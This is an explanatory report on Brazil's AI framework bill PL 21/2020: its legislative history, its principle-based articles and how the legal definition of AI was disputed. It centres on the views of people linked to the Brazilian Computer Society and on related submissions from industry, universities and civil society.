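# The Brazilian Computer Society's positions on PL 21/2020, the Chamber of Deputies' AI framework bill

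## The bill that the Chamber approved and the society that commented on it

PL 21/2020 was a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) to set general rules for artificial intelligence in Brazil. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, approved it on 29 September 2021, but the Senate never passed it in that form. The approved text had only ten articles, which stated aims and principles and left most detailed duties to later rules. Lawyers call this approach principle-based, or "light-touch" when a law adds few obligations or penalties.

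Several people connected with the Brazilian Computer Society (Sociedade Brasileira de Computação, SBC) commented on the bill, and much of what they wrote appeared under their own names. A signed article in the society's magazine gives its author's view, while the society's view can come only from a text issued in its name or from someone who formally represents it.

### The society and its working group

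In the editorial of *Ética e Regulação na Inteligência Artificial*, a 2022 issue of the society's magazine *Computação Brasil* on AI ethics and regulation, the SBC's president, Raimundo José de Araújo Macêdo, traced the society back to 1978. He wrote that it had 27 special committees, which run its annual scientific meetings and together cover almost every area of computing. The AI committee organises BRACIS, a yearly conference on intelligent systems, with the committees on computational intelligence and natural language processing.

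These committees exist for scientific discussion. For questions of law, the SBC had a newer working group. Macêdo wrote in a July 2022 editorial that the SBC had set it up a year earlier to discuss AI regulation with various parts of society. It was therefore created in about mid-2021, when the bill was entering its last months in the Chamber. The editorial does not name the group's members or take a position on PL 21/2020.

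### From Bismarck's draft to the vote

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará for the Democratic Labour Party (PDT), introduced the bill on 4 February 2020, according to the technology legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Krost notes in *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* that it went to the Chamber's committee on science, technology, communication and informatics on 12 February.

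The draft had 16 articles and was more demanding than the text that eventually passed. Salomão, Leme and colleagues (2022) analysed it in *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, written for a research centre of the Getulio Vargas Foundation. (The note carries a later date, but its footnotes cite pages consulted in July 2021, before the vote.) Articles 7 and 8 covered the rights of affected people and how they could defend those rights, and Article 9 listed duties for those who develop or operate AI. The note concluded that this was binding law rather than a recommendation. Yet the draft set no penalties for breaking it, whereas the European Commission's 2021 proposal included fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. One of the note's nine researchers was André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, the SBC's vice-president since 2019. His biography in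 the note mentions his university chair and several other posts, but not the SBC.

On 6 July 2021 the Chamber took up a request for urgency, a procedure that allows a floor vote before the committees have finished their work. According to the official summary of that sitting, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (2021), Talíria Petrone of the left-wing Socialism and Liberty Party (PSOL) asked the Chamber's president to publish the agenda with proper notice. Salomão and colleagues objected to the urgency itself, which they thought incompatible with the debate the subject needed. They pointed out that the European proposal had drawn 1,215 contributions in consultation before publication, and they wanted more hearings, public consultations and a dedicated working group.

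Two days after the urgency vote, on 8 July, the Chamber's science committee heard from Paulo Curado, innovation director of the research centre CPQD, at a hearing for which his slides survive as *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 021/2020 Inteligência Artificial*. Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection school and research association, also spoke at a hearing of the committee. In a follow-up note, Data Privacy Brasil (2021) accepted that principles can be useful while a technology is still changing, but argued that a law consisting almost entirely of principles would be too weak to enforce. It asked for a mixture of principles and firmer rules.

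The rapporteur, Luísa Canziani of the Brazilian Labour Party (PTB), took the opposite approach, replacing the whole bill with a substitute text. ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), an industry text in favour of the substitute, dates it to 28 September, the day before the vote. The change shows in the Chamber's official summary, which described a bill on "principles, rights and duties" in July and one on "foundations, principles and guidelines" by the end of September.

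The sitting of 29 September began with an attempt to take the bill off the agenda. Canziani then delivered the committee's opinion from the floor, and Leo de Brito of the Workers' Party (PT) asked for a one-session postponement and for adjustments to the text. He later withdrew his party's blocking motions (Câmara dos Deputados, *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021*, 2021), and the PT voted in favour. The bill passed by 413 votes to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

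According to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*, Canziani told the Chamber that she had taken risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD. She said that failing to approve the bill that day would hold back investment. PSOL was the only party to oppose the bill. The Rio Times reported that Petrone acknowledged the text had improved but wanted more public hearings and a debate as long and broad as the one that preceded Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil. Otherwise, she warned, gaps might surprise everyone once the law was in force.

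The Chamber also rejected two amendments. One would have required an impact study, with a public report, before high-risk AI could be developed. Congresso em Foco describes the other as a mechanism for users to take part in preventing discrimination, while TozziniFreire describes it as a requirement for diversity measures in public administration. The next day the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, sent the bill to the Senate with a letter, which appears at the end of an English translation of the bill, the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020). The formal reading in the Senate did not take place until 3 February 2022, according to its register, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020).

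### What the ten articles contained

Article 1 of the official text of the Câmara dos Deputados states the bill's purpose, Article 2 defines AI systems, and Article 3 lists seven aims. The first is scientific and technological development, and the others include competitiveness, a place for Brazil in global value chains, better public services and protection of the environment. Bismarck's list had included research into AI that is ethical and free of prejudice, and the reduction of social and regional inequalities, but neither phrase appears in Article 3. Data Privacy Brasil had already found the draft's aims too economic, and the substitute's aims were even more so.

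The foundations in Article 4 grew from five to fifteen. Human rights, non-discrimination and privacy stayed on the list, which now also included national defence and the "freedom of business models". Respect for labour rights, which the draft had mentioned, dropped out. The article also encourages self-regulation through codes of conduct and guides to good practice, and its last paragraph allows these to serve as "indicative elements of compliance" (*elementos indicativos de conformidade*). A company could therefore have pointed to its industry's code as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that it was following the law.

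Article 5 contains eight principles, and their wording is uneven. The neutrality principle is expressly a "recommendation" that developers and operators try to find and reduce biases that conflict with existing law. The non-discrimination principle is "mitigation of the possibility" of using systems for discriminatory, illicit or abusive ends. The official Portuguese lists these three kinds of ends separately, but CyberBRICS's *Non-official Translation of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Bill, n. 21/2020* has the narrower "illicit or abusive discriminatory purposes".

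Two principles have more substance. Under "responsible innovation", those who develop and operate systems in use must document their internal management process and answer for the results, within the limits of their own part in them. Transparency is the only principle in the form of a right to information, and it covers three things:

- whether a person is communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot;
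- who operates the system;
- the general criteria by which it works, but only where there is a potential for "relevant risk" to fundamental rights.

Trade secrets limit all three.

Article 6 sets stricter requirements for government. It allows specific rules for AI "only when absolutely necessary" (*apenas quando absolutamente necessárias*) to secure compliance with existing law, and they must come from the body already responsible for the sector. A health regulator that wanted a rule for diagnostic software would have had to meet that standard, then weigh the software's concrete risks against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. It would also have needed a public consultation and a regulatory impact analysis. Such an analysis covers the effects of a proposed rule, whereas the impact study in the rejected amendment would have covered the AI system.

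The bill is "risk-based" only in a limited sense. It doesn't list high-risk uses or prohibit any uses. The administration should encourage innovation with flexible techniques where risk is low. If it finds high risk in a particular case, it "may" request information about safety measures, again subject to trade secrets. According to TozziniFreire, earlier versions also let public authorities request impact reports on a system's life cycle and safeguards, but the approved text left that power out.

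Article 6 requires future rules on liability to be based on fault (*responsabilidade subjetiva*) unless another law provides otherwise. An injured person would have to show that a developer or operator had acted wrongly, and the rules would have to take into account how far each had taken part and how it could demonstrate reasonable efforts to comply. There are two exceptions. In consumer relations, a company is liable regardless of fault, but only to the extent of its actual participation in the harm. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, are liable for damage their agents cause to others, and can recover the money from an agent who acted with intent or fault.

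The remaining articles cover promotion and administration. Article 7 encourages investment, training and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed supervision. Article 8 leaves sectoral bodies, under federal regulation, to monitor risk management, recognise self-regulatory institutions and "establish rights, duties, and responsibilities". Article 9 reserves AI legislation to the federal level, and Article 10 delays entry into force by 90 days.

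These articles do not create a new authority or set a fine, and they omit the draft's separate provisions on individual rights and the duties of AI agents. Article 8 postponed such matters to regulators who know their sectors, but with a strong presumption against acting, because the regulators would have had to satisfy Article 6 before writing any specific rule. In the bill's defense, Canziani argued that the law should not confine a constantly changing technology.

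### A refused loan under the bill

Suppose a bank's scoring model rejects a woman's online loan application, and no employee looks at the file. The model learned from past loans, so Article 2 covers it.

The bank would have had to tell her if she was typing to a chatbot, and to identify itself as the system's operator. She could have learned the general criteria, for instance that the model weighs income, debts and payment history, only if the system posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights, a threshold that the bill does not define. Even then, the bank could have invoked trade secrecy to withhold the criteria, and Article 5 would have given her no right to know which of them led to her rejection. IRIS's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), a research institute's submission to the jurists whom the Senate had asked for a new draft, criticised these restrictions because they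 could make information about AI systems harder to get.

The bill would not have required the bank to have a person reconsider the refusal or to publish an impact study. Brazil's 2018 data protection law already let people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing. The bill called for harmony with that law and would have left this right unchanged.

The Central Bank, as the sector's regulator, could have asked about the model's safeguards if it found the risk to be high. It could have imposed a penalty only under powers it held from other laws.

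If the refusal was unlawful and caused her a loss, the woman could have claimed compensation as a consumer without proving fault. A job applicant rejected by a similar model would have been in a weaker position, because an applicant is not the employer's customer. Article 6 steered future rules for such cases towards liability based on fault, so unless another law helped, the applicant would probably have had to show what the employer or developer did wrong.

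## What the society's officers and authors said about a principle-based law

The SBC appears to have issued no note, letter or news item on PL 21/2020 in its own name in 2021 or 2022. The record consists of a technical note that its vice-president signed in another capacity and a magazine issue in which invited authors gave their own views. The society is not named in the industry manifesto of September 2021 or in Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas*, the programme of the hearings that the Senate's Commission of Jurists held in April and May 2022. The commission, which was drafting a replacement for the bill, also took written submissions. Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a draft summary by the Senate's legislative consultants, lists dozens of contributors, including the Brazilian Diabetes Society, but the SBC does not appear from the third entry onwards. The SBC's working group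 on AI regulation may still have talked to legislators in private.

### The technical note of August 2021

The note came from a centre of the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV) that studies the courts, but under a disclaimer at the front, its authors alone are responsible for it. It therefore does not commit the FGV, and it is even weaker evidence of the SBC's view, since the society's only visible link to it is André Carvalho's signature. Seven of the nine signatories had legal backgrounds. The other two, Carvalho and José Leovigildo Coelho, who worked on technology projects at the FGV, came from computing. The note does not record who wrote which part, so no single point can safely be attributed to Carvalho.

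In the version they signed on 16 August 2021, six weeks before the vote, Salomão and colleagues had no doubt that Brazil needed a law on AI, and they thought Congress was right to be debating one. They approved of the resemblance between the principles in Bismarck's draft and those of the OECD and of governments as different as Singapore's and India's, but they worried that the draft settled too little. Countries that agree on a word such as "transparency" may still disagree about what it requires. Principles this vague, they argued, leave so much room for interpretation that they can cause conflict and legal uncertainty. They also feared that without more debate Brazil would simply import other countries' ethical standards. They wanted the general law to be followed by more specific rules for particular sectors, and cited the National Council of Justice's 2020 rules on AI in the courts as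 an example.

Their discussion of transparency shows what they meant by vague. The draft gave people a right to clear and adequate information about a system's criteria and procedures. Some models are too opaque for anyone to explain completely, and some explanation techniques produce equations that only a specialist can follow. Would a developer comply by handing over the equations, or would it have to give up those techniques? The draft did not settle the matter. Salomão and colleagues asked Congress to separate interpretability, which is how far a person can understand a model as it stands, from explainability, which is the active effort to make its reasoning understandable. They also distinguished six kinds of explanation:

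- the reasons for a decision;
- who designed and managed the system;
- which data it processed;
- what its makers did to keep it fair;
- what they did to make it safe and accurate;
- how they monitored its effects on people.

A bank explaining a refused loan could have given any one of these and believed that it had obeyed the law.

Salomão and colleagues found Bismarck's caution on risk understandable, because no other country had a legal proposal that dealt with responsibility in detail when he introduced the draft in February 2020. By 2021 the European Commission had published one. It placed heavy requirements on high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight, and required little more than basic information from other systems. Its fines were also graded, with the lowest set at 2% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities false information. Salomão and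 colleagues recommended a similar design for Brazil, with strict control only where the risk was high, and noted that the European approach was meant to keep compliance costs down.

They also wanted responsibility to depend on risk. The word they used, *responsabilização*, can mean accountability or legal liability, and they did not say in the recommendation whether an injured person should have to prove fault. The note therefore can't be cited for or against the fault-based rule that Canziani later put into Article 6.

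The draft would also have let public authorities request impact reports. The note's signatories asked under what conditions authorities could do so and what the reports should contain. If this was unclear, developers might hold back for fear of breaking the law, and the question would end up in the courts. Defenders of light-touch laws usually make this point about rules that are too strict, but here it applies to a rule with too little detail. The signatories proposed specifying the reports' purpose and encouraging or even requiring quality seals for AI systems.

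Canziani's substitute text met only some of these requests. It addressed risk but did not include impact reports or penalties, and the vote came too soon for the consultations the note had called for. Fernanda Bragança and Renata Braga, two of the note's signatories, wrote in the July 2022 issue of Computação Brasil that the substitute had taken up the idea of levels of risk, but "still in a very generic way". In 2022 the FGV centre also complained to the Commission of Jurists that the text neither set out responsibilities clearly nor fixed penalties, according to Senado Federal. The complaint as quoted by Senado Federal matches a sentence in the 2021 note, so the centre may just have sent in its old text. But the complaint fits the substitute even better than the draft, because Canziani had removed the article on duties.

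### The July 2022 magazine

Carvalho introduced that issue of Computação Brasil, which contains seven articles by eleven authors. He wrote that the contributors, who were not all from computing, had been invited to give their own points of view. He then named two difficulties facing Congress. The first was that AI has a great many uses, with different risks and degrees of autonomy. The second was that legislators have to reduce risk and assign responsibility while still supporting research and new technology. He mentioned that the Chamber had approved a bill but did not say whether he thought it dealt with either difficulty. This is the closest a serving SBC officer came to commenting on PL 21/2020 in the magazine.

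Because of Carvalho's first difficulty, Cristina Godoy Bernardo de Oliveira, João Paulo Cândia Veiga and Fabio Cozman doubted that any single law could work. All three taught at the University of São Paulo, in law, political science and engineering, and Cozman had once coordinated the SBC's special committee on AI. They counted five AI bills and thought PL 21/2020 was the most likely to take effect. They conceded that sanctions make people comply and that clear rules reduce the risk that courts in different places will contradict each other. But they argued that statutes are costly to follow and slow to change, and that AI has too many uses for one text to cover. They called a general legal framework "almost impossible" and wanted specific laws for sensitive fields such as military AI and civil aviation.

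Elsewhere they would have chosen the model by sector. They thought self-regulation suited well-organised industries whose companies fear scandal, and banks were their main example. Brazilian banks had already drawn up a voluntary code on payroll loans. Banks could also decide for themselves whether customers who move to a competitor can take with them the conclusions the old bank's software has drawn about them. Young companies in unstable markets have less money to police themselves, so the three authors recommended co-regulation there, with a public authority sharing the work. They cited the data protection law and its national authority as a model, and also recommended co-regulation for robotics and for neural networks, which are hard to make transparent.

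This scheme sorts some cases by industry and others by technique, and these criteria can conflict. If a bank scores loan applicants with a neural network, the industry points to self-regulation but the technique points to co-regulation. Oliveira, Veiga and Cozman don't explain which should take precedence. Their argument also poses problems for both sides of the dispute over PL 21/2020, because it supports the bill's preference for sector rules and codes of conduct but counts against any general framework, however light.

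Bragança and Braga were more open to a general law. They wrote that principles were the international trend, and they read the approved text as letting particular sectors add their own rules later. They worried about the wording, because vague principles would bring back the uncertainty they had warned of in the FGV note. They wanted a balance, because a law that was too rigid could discourage development and one that was too flexible could be ineffective and cause harm. They opened with a Stanford comparison from 2020 that placed Brazil 23rd of 26 countries for AI overall and 24th for private investment. Those rankings are a reason to care about investment, but they predate any Brazilian AI law, so they don't show that regulation kept investors away.

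In an article on ethics that was not about the bill, Flávio Corrêa da Silva and Nina Hirata, computer scientists at the University of São Paulo, offered a test of whether a principle is precise enough. People must be able to turn it into technical requirements and measure whether a system meets them, for instance with a metric for impartiality. The bill includes no such measure for its promise to mitigate "the possibility" of discriminatory use. Corrêa da Silva and Hirata considered legal rules and inspection important, but thought an ethical culture mattered more.

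Patricia Gomes Rêgo de Almeida was the Chamber's coordinator of innovation, governance and digital strategy. Her article does not discuss PL 21/2020, but the bill's supporters would have agreed with part of it. She argued that legislators should be careful about putting details into a statute, because legislation is slow and AI is still immature. Codes of conduct, standards and certificates can adapt faster, but she thought they lose their effect if compliance is too optional. She therefore wanted to combine them with binding law, with a regulator linking the two.

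In Almeida's model, the regulator works with universities and standards bodies to tell the legislature about new uses of AI and their risks. It also assesses the likely impact of draft laws and certifies and audits AI products. When a case reaches court, the regulator's staff can help the judge understand whether a company followed the relevant standards. A national committee with members from the three branches of government, academia and the standards bodies heads the system. PL 21/2020 left each sector to its own regulator and gave nobody this coordinating role. Almeida did not choose between one general law and several specific ones. She differs from Oliveira, Veiga and Cozman mostly on whether separate sector rules need a national system to coordinate them.

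Their proposal conflicts more sharply with that of Marlo Souza, who chaired the SBC's special committee on natural language processing. He wanted a rule for every sector under which anyone subject to an algorithmic decision would know about it and know which of their data the system used. He also wanted developers to document their design choices for oversight bodies. One of his examples was hospital triage software that handles some varieties of the language badly, making it harder for their speakers to get care. The bill's right to be told when one is dealing with a chatbot would not have helped a patient whose file such software had sorted without their knowledge, and its transparency principle did not cover the data used.

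Souza also supported impact assessment, but he warned that the impacts listed in a report are the evaluators' own constructions and are reliable only if they represent the harm that people actually suffer. He argued that whether an assessment leads to a remedy depends on who holds power among those involved, so he pointed to projects that include affected people in the design and evaluation of a system. By Souza's reasoning, even the impact study in the amendment that the Chamber rejected would have been of limited use if the developer had carried it out alone.

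Several contributors also cared about who writes the rules. Bragança and Braga complained that the Commission of Jurists had no technical members and no public servants who worked with AI. They acknowledged that technical experts had spoken at its hearings, and the programme in Senado Federal includes people such as the computer scientist Nina da Hora. But witnesses speak for only a few minutes and, unlike members, don't help decide the text.

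Claudia Bauzer Medeiros, the SBC's president from 2003 to 2006, gave the society three roles: first advising legislators, then studying AI ethics with other scientific societies, and educating its members and the public. She did not claim that it had advised anyone on PL 21/2020. Her article shows why legislators might need the help. It describes a cycle in which algorithms produce new data, the new data lead to changes in the algorithms, and people can introduce bias at any point, on purpose or out of ignorance. Article 6 of the bill would have tied liability to each party's share in the harm, and on her account that share could be very hard to work out.

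Veiga, who had co-written that a general framework was almost impossible, also advised legislators on improving one, though not for the SBC. He represented his university's Center for Artificial Intelligence at a hearing, and he and the lawyer Thiago Gomes Marcilio sent the commission a table of drafting suggestions. The Senate's consultants filed the table under individual contributions and counted it among three submissions that either rebuilt the bill or amended it in minute detail, according to Senado Federal.

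### The industry's case for the substitute text

The fifteen entities behind the manifesto that ABES published included associations of software companies, retailers, credit bureaus and internet platforms, as well as the Brazilian Association of Artificial Intelligence. They wanted Congress to pass Canziani's text and leave the details to later laws and regulations. They argued that AI is much broader than data protection because it will also help to find oil and run farms, often without any personal data, so prior prohibitions could do economic damage well beyond the cases that worried people. They thought it better to encourage good practice and let each sector's regulator judge the risks in context. In their view, Brazil needed neither a new authority nor specific penalties for AI, because its constitution, laws and institutions already protected individual rights and it had little public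 money to spare.

Some of the case for a principle-based law holds up well against the objections. Carvalho also stressed the variety of AI's uses, and Oliveira, Veiga and Cozman based their whole argument on it. Almeida shared the concern about detail in statutes. Her support for a regulator contradicts this less than it seems to, because she allowed that existing bodies could divide the work among themselves.

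The claim that existing law was enough is weaker, because it holds only where an older law already contains the duty, as consumer law does for a faulty service. The bill also created new duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, or documenting how a company manages its systems. A company that ignored one of these would have faced a penalty only if it had also broken some other law. The lack of penalties that Salomão and colleagues complained of would have mattered most for these duties. The manifesto's signatories needed the new principles to add something to existing law, but the more those principles added, the less existing penalties would have covered them.

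Existing law also had gaps. In her article on biometrics, Anne Canuto called the data protection law a great advance, but thought Brazil still needed good supervision and ways to secure compliance with it. She also wanted clearer treatment of some questions about biometric data. Weak enforcement can do lasting harm here because people can't replace stolen fingerprints the way they can replace passwords.

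The signatories proposed to fill such gaps with sector regulation "when necessary". But Article 6 set a much stricter condition for such regulation, so the industry's plan relied on regulators to add details that the bill discouraged them from adding.

The manifesto's signatories admitted that the real risks of AI still needed study and that a detailed debate lay ahead, and Salomão and colleagues in the FGV group would have agreed. The signatories wanted to pass the principles before that debate, while the FGV group wanted the debate first. The group did not discuss the fact that waiting would have left Brazil without a general AI law in the meantime. But the Chamber's text also included rules for how future regulators should act, so passing it early would have settled part of the debate in advance.

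The submissions to the Senate in 2022 were divided in the same way. Most private-sector submissions praised the principle-based approach, according to Senado Federal, while several from universities and civil society criticized it as too weak. A research group at Mackenzie Presbyterian University objected that the bill did not define which bodies could enforce it. ABES now wrote that a law should deal only with aspects of AI that existing legislation did not cover. IP.rec, a law and technology institute in Recife, also wanted a law that filled gaps, but thought it a serious mistake to try to do that with general principles.

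## What should count as artificial intelligence in the law

PL 21/2020 applied only to systems that met the definition in Article 2. If a bank's software fell outside that definition, the bill gave the bank's customers no protection.

### The wording of Article 2

The article consists of a general clause, a list of techniques and an exclusion. Under the general clause, in the official text of the Câmara dos Deputados, an AI system is a computer-based system that works from objectives set by people. By processing data and information, it can "learn to perceive and to interpret the external environment" and to interact with it. It does this by making predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. It also uses techniques such as these:

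- machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote;
- systems based on knowledge or logic, which reason from stored facts and rules;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian inference (revising probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation, which look for a good solution among many possible ones.

The list is open, so a technique not on it can still count. But a system that uses a listed technique must still meet the general clause. A final paragraph excludes automation that runs only on preset programming parameters and can't learn in the way the general clause describes.

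Article 9 describes AI systems a second time, as "technological representations" that come from informatics and computer science. A payroll program would fit that description as well as a neural network does. The phrase seems intended to bring AI under the federal government's constitutional power over informatics.

Bismarck's earlier draft covered any computational system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, for objectives set by people. Canziani's substitute text added the learning requirement, the list and the exclusion. Her list is almost the same as the one in Annex I of the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Under that proposal, software built with a listed technique was AI if it produced outputs for human-defined objectives, whether or not it learned. Canziani's text also required the system to learn, and some of the listed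 techniques do not meet that requirement.

### Four systems under the definition

| System | Is its technique on the list? | Does it learn? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network credit scorer | Yes, machine learning | Yes, from past loans | Covered |
| Hand-written expert system | Yes, knowledge or logic | No | Probably excluded |
| Ordinary linear regression | Yes, statistics | Only by fitting a few numbers to data | Uncertain, probably covered |
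| Fixed payroll script | No | No | Excluded |

The payroll script is the easiest case because the exclusion fits it exactly. It multiplies salaries by rates that someone typed in, and a programmer updates it when the tax table changes.

A neural network adjusts thousands of internal weights until its estimates match how past loans turned out. Many banks would freeze those weights before using the model, so it would stop learning at that point. Supervised learning usually works this way, and Article 2 names supervised learning, so the clause can hardly require a system to keep learning while in use.

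An expert system applies rules that specialists have written down. Suppose a bank's credit officers write the rules for one, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed half of their income. The second item on the list, knowledge-based systems, describes this software well, but the final paragraph seems to exclude it because it does not learn and its rules are preset. A refused customer could argue that Congress would not have listed knowledge-based systems only to exclude them. The bank could answer that the item still covers systems that combine written rules with a component that learns. The bank probably has the better argument because the exclusion is explicit, although a neural network might have refused the customer's loan on the same grounds.

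Linear regression is harder. To predict the loss on a loan, an analyst might use a formula like this:

predicted loss = a + b × income + c × debts

A program chooses the values of a, b and c that best fit past loans. It learns in the same sense as the neural network does, but it sets three numbers instead of thousands. If the analyst then types those numbers into a spreadsheet, the result looks like the payroll script, a fixed formula that someone entered. A neural network that is no longer being trained is also a fixed formula, though a much longer one. Article 2 has no threshold of complexity that would let a court treat the spreadsheet and the network differently.

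### The FGV note on Bismarck's wording

Salomão and colleagues, including André Carvalho, signed a note on Bismarck's draft in August 2021, before the learning requirement and the exclusion were added. They objected first to having a law on "the use of artificial intelligence". They argued that AI is a field of knowledge and that the law should govern how people apply it. They compared such a law to one on the use of trigonometry, which nobody needs, although a tool that uses trigonometry to make decisions on its own could be dangerous enough to regulate. They therefore wanted Article 1 to refer to the development and use of autonomous decision-making tools based on AI.

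They also thought the draft's definition confused technical terms and could cause legal uncertainty. In particular, they found "objectives defined by man" too vague and out of line with the technical literature. Canziani kept the idea and changed only "man" to "humans".

The note defined AI as a system, run on a computing device, that uses one or more AI algorithms, mainly those of machine learning. The footnote to its explanation of machine learning cites a textbook that Carvalho co-wrote, which may hint at who drafted the passage. The definition is somewhat circular, because a reader must already know which algorithms belong to AI, but the note also names several branches of the field, including natural language processing, computer vision, robot control and the older symbolic methods that work with explicit rules. Hand-written expert systems would therefore count as AI, despite the emphasis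 on machine learning. The exclusion in the approved text would leave them out.

Salomão and colleagues also rewrote the draft's definitions of a system's life cycle and of "knowledge in artificial intelligence". They wanted the life cycle to include steps such as choosing performance measures and testing the software. Canziani's text dropped both terms and defined only "artificial intelligence system". According to Senado Federal, the Ministry of Economy's department for innovation and digital transformation later asked for a section of definitions so that regulators and judges could work with more certainty.

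### Too narrow or too broad

Most of the written contributions from universities to the Senate's Commission of Jurists in 2022 called the definition too narrow. Sarlet, Corrêa and Oliveira (2022) made the most detailed case in *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei 5051/19, 21/2020 e 872/2021*. They wrote for an AI ethics group and a graduate law programme at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul, but stated that the note was not the university's opinion.

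Sarlet and colleagues argued that the final paragraph would exclude industrial robots that follow preset rules, as well as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which used search and symbolic representations. Some software agents act on programmed beliefs and goals without learning, and researchers have long called them AI. Sarlet and colleagues also pointed to autonomous weapons that run on preset rules, and to Atlas, a Boston Dynamics robot developed with classical optimisation techniques. Optimisation is on the bill's list, so Atlas shows the same conflict as the expert system. The weapons are the more serious example because they can do great harm without having learned anything.

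Sarlet and colleagues proposed deleting the exclusion and replacing the learning requirement with the ability to pursue goals while interacting with the environment. They also recommended the European draft as a model, because it listed techniques without excluding any systems.

Other academic groups asked for a "broader" or "more generic" concept. One of them wanted this so that the law would cover objectives that a machine sets for itself. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights organisations, instead objected that the phrase about learning to perceive and interpret the environment was too imprecise to work as a legal test. The four cases support that objection, since it is unclear what a credit scorer "perceives".

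Industry bodies disagreed with one another. Senado Federal quotes ABES, the software companies' association, praising the substitute for limiting its scope, because the law might otherwise have regulated spreadsheet formulas. The technology association Brasscom wanted a narrow definition that distinguished traditional software from systems that learn. Febraban, the banks' federation, called the definition "too broad" because software can make predictions or automated decisions without being AI. This criticism applies more to Bismarck's draft than to the approved text, which already required learning, although linear regression shows that it still had some force. São Paulo's trade and industry federations asked for a generic definition that each sector could refine.

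Brasscom and the Information Technology Industry Council, an international trade body, warned against a broad definition and recommended the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. But the OECD's definition at the time did not require a system to learn, so adopting it would probably have widened the law's scope.

Some in civil society also supported the exclusion. IRIS agreed with Brasscom that automation should be left out, and one civil society submission called the final paragraph correct.

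In Europe, *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), whose authors also advise companies on AI, had already argued that the Commission's list would classify almost all software as AI. Canziani's learning requirement reduced that risk for Brazil, but it also excluded systems that computer scientists regard as AI.

### The VADER test

In the research paper *How VADER is your AI?*, Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) tried to make such disputes easier to settle with a common test for legal definitions. One of the five authors, Thais Batista, was the SBC's president in 2023, but she signed the paper as a member of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, and it does not state a position of the SBC. Bezerra and colleagues first posted it in February 2024 and revised it in January 2025. They scored the Senate's later bill, PL 2338/2023, but not PL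 21/2020.

VADER stands for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation". The test has six premises:

1. The definition does not favour particular technologies or name ones that may become obsolete.
2. Its technical terms are unambiguous.
3. It uses objective terms and avoids ideas such as consciousness.
4. It leaves out work from fields outside information and communication technology (ICT), such as statistics and engineering.
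5. It leaves out ICT that is not AI.
6. It includes all AI techniques.

To check the last three, Bezerra and colleagues compiled 41 examples. Thirteen are techniques that in their view only AI systems use, including supervised learning, Bayesian networks, evolutionary algorithms and logical agents. Another 20 belong to computing but not to AI, such as compilers, databases and dashboards. The other eight come from outside ICT, including linear regression, the thermostat and the steam engine governor.

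Each definition gets one of three labels. A definition that breaks any of premises 1, 4 or 5 is a "critical risk", because the law could distort the market or regulate things that are not AI. A definition that breaks only premise 2, 3 or 6 is labelled "revision needed", and one that breaks none is "appropriate for regulation". The first two labels don't show how many premises a definition breaks.

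Bezerra and colleagues assessed six definitions and found none of them appropriate. They judged that the definition in the EU's AI Act needed revision and that the other five, two from the OECD and one each from the American, British and Brazilian bills, were critical risks. They found that the Brazilian wording, which closely follows the OECD's 2023 definition, broke premises 4 and 5 because it could cover a thermostat or a business dashboard. It also broke premise 2 because the bill uses "AI agents" for people and companies, whereas in computer science an agent is usually a program. They proposed listing techniques that only AI uses. The first version of PL 2338/2023 had a list, which they thought had helped to exclude other software, but the Senate removed it.

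The results depend heavily on how the authors sorted the examples. They count supervised learning as AI and linear regression as statistics, although many machine-learning courses teach regression as simple supervised learning. They justify this by distinguishing models that assume how the data arose from models that do not, which a judge might find hard to apply. Their remedy is a list of techniques, which can become obsolete, so it is hard to reconcile with their first premise. The thermostat example is also debatable, because the OECD's wording requires a system to "infer", and it is unclear whether a thermostat does more than react to temperature.

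Even so, the test helps explain how some critics could find a definition too narrow and others find the same one too broad. Both can be right because they have different systems in mind. Article 2 probably covered linear regression, which Bezerra and colleagues place outside AI. It probably excluded logical agents that don't learn, which they count as AI. They warn against this second fault, a focus on learning that leaves out search and reasoning. Correcting one fault can make the other worse. The goal-based wording that Sarlet and colleagues proposed would cover Deep Blue but might also cover a digital thermostat.

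### The definition in PL 2338/2023

The version of PL 2338/2023 that the Senate approved in December 2024 dropped the learning requirement. In the English translation given by Bezerra and colleagues, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers" from data or information how to produce outputs. Its autonomy can vary, and its objectives can be explicit or implicit, so people no longer have to define them. The outputs now include content, so the definition covers generative AI such as chatbots that write text. It has no list of techniques and no equivalent of the exclusion of preset automation.

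The definition still covers the neural-network scorer and probably covers linear regression. It should exclude the payroll script on an ordinary reading of "infers", but if a thermostat infers, it is hard to see why a payroll script doesn't.

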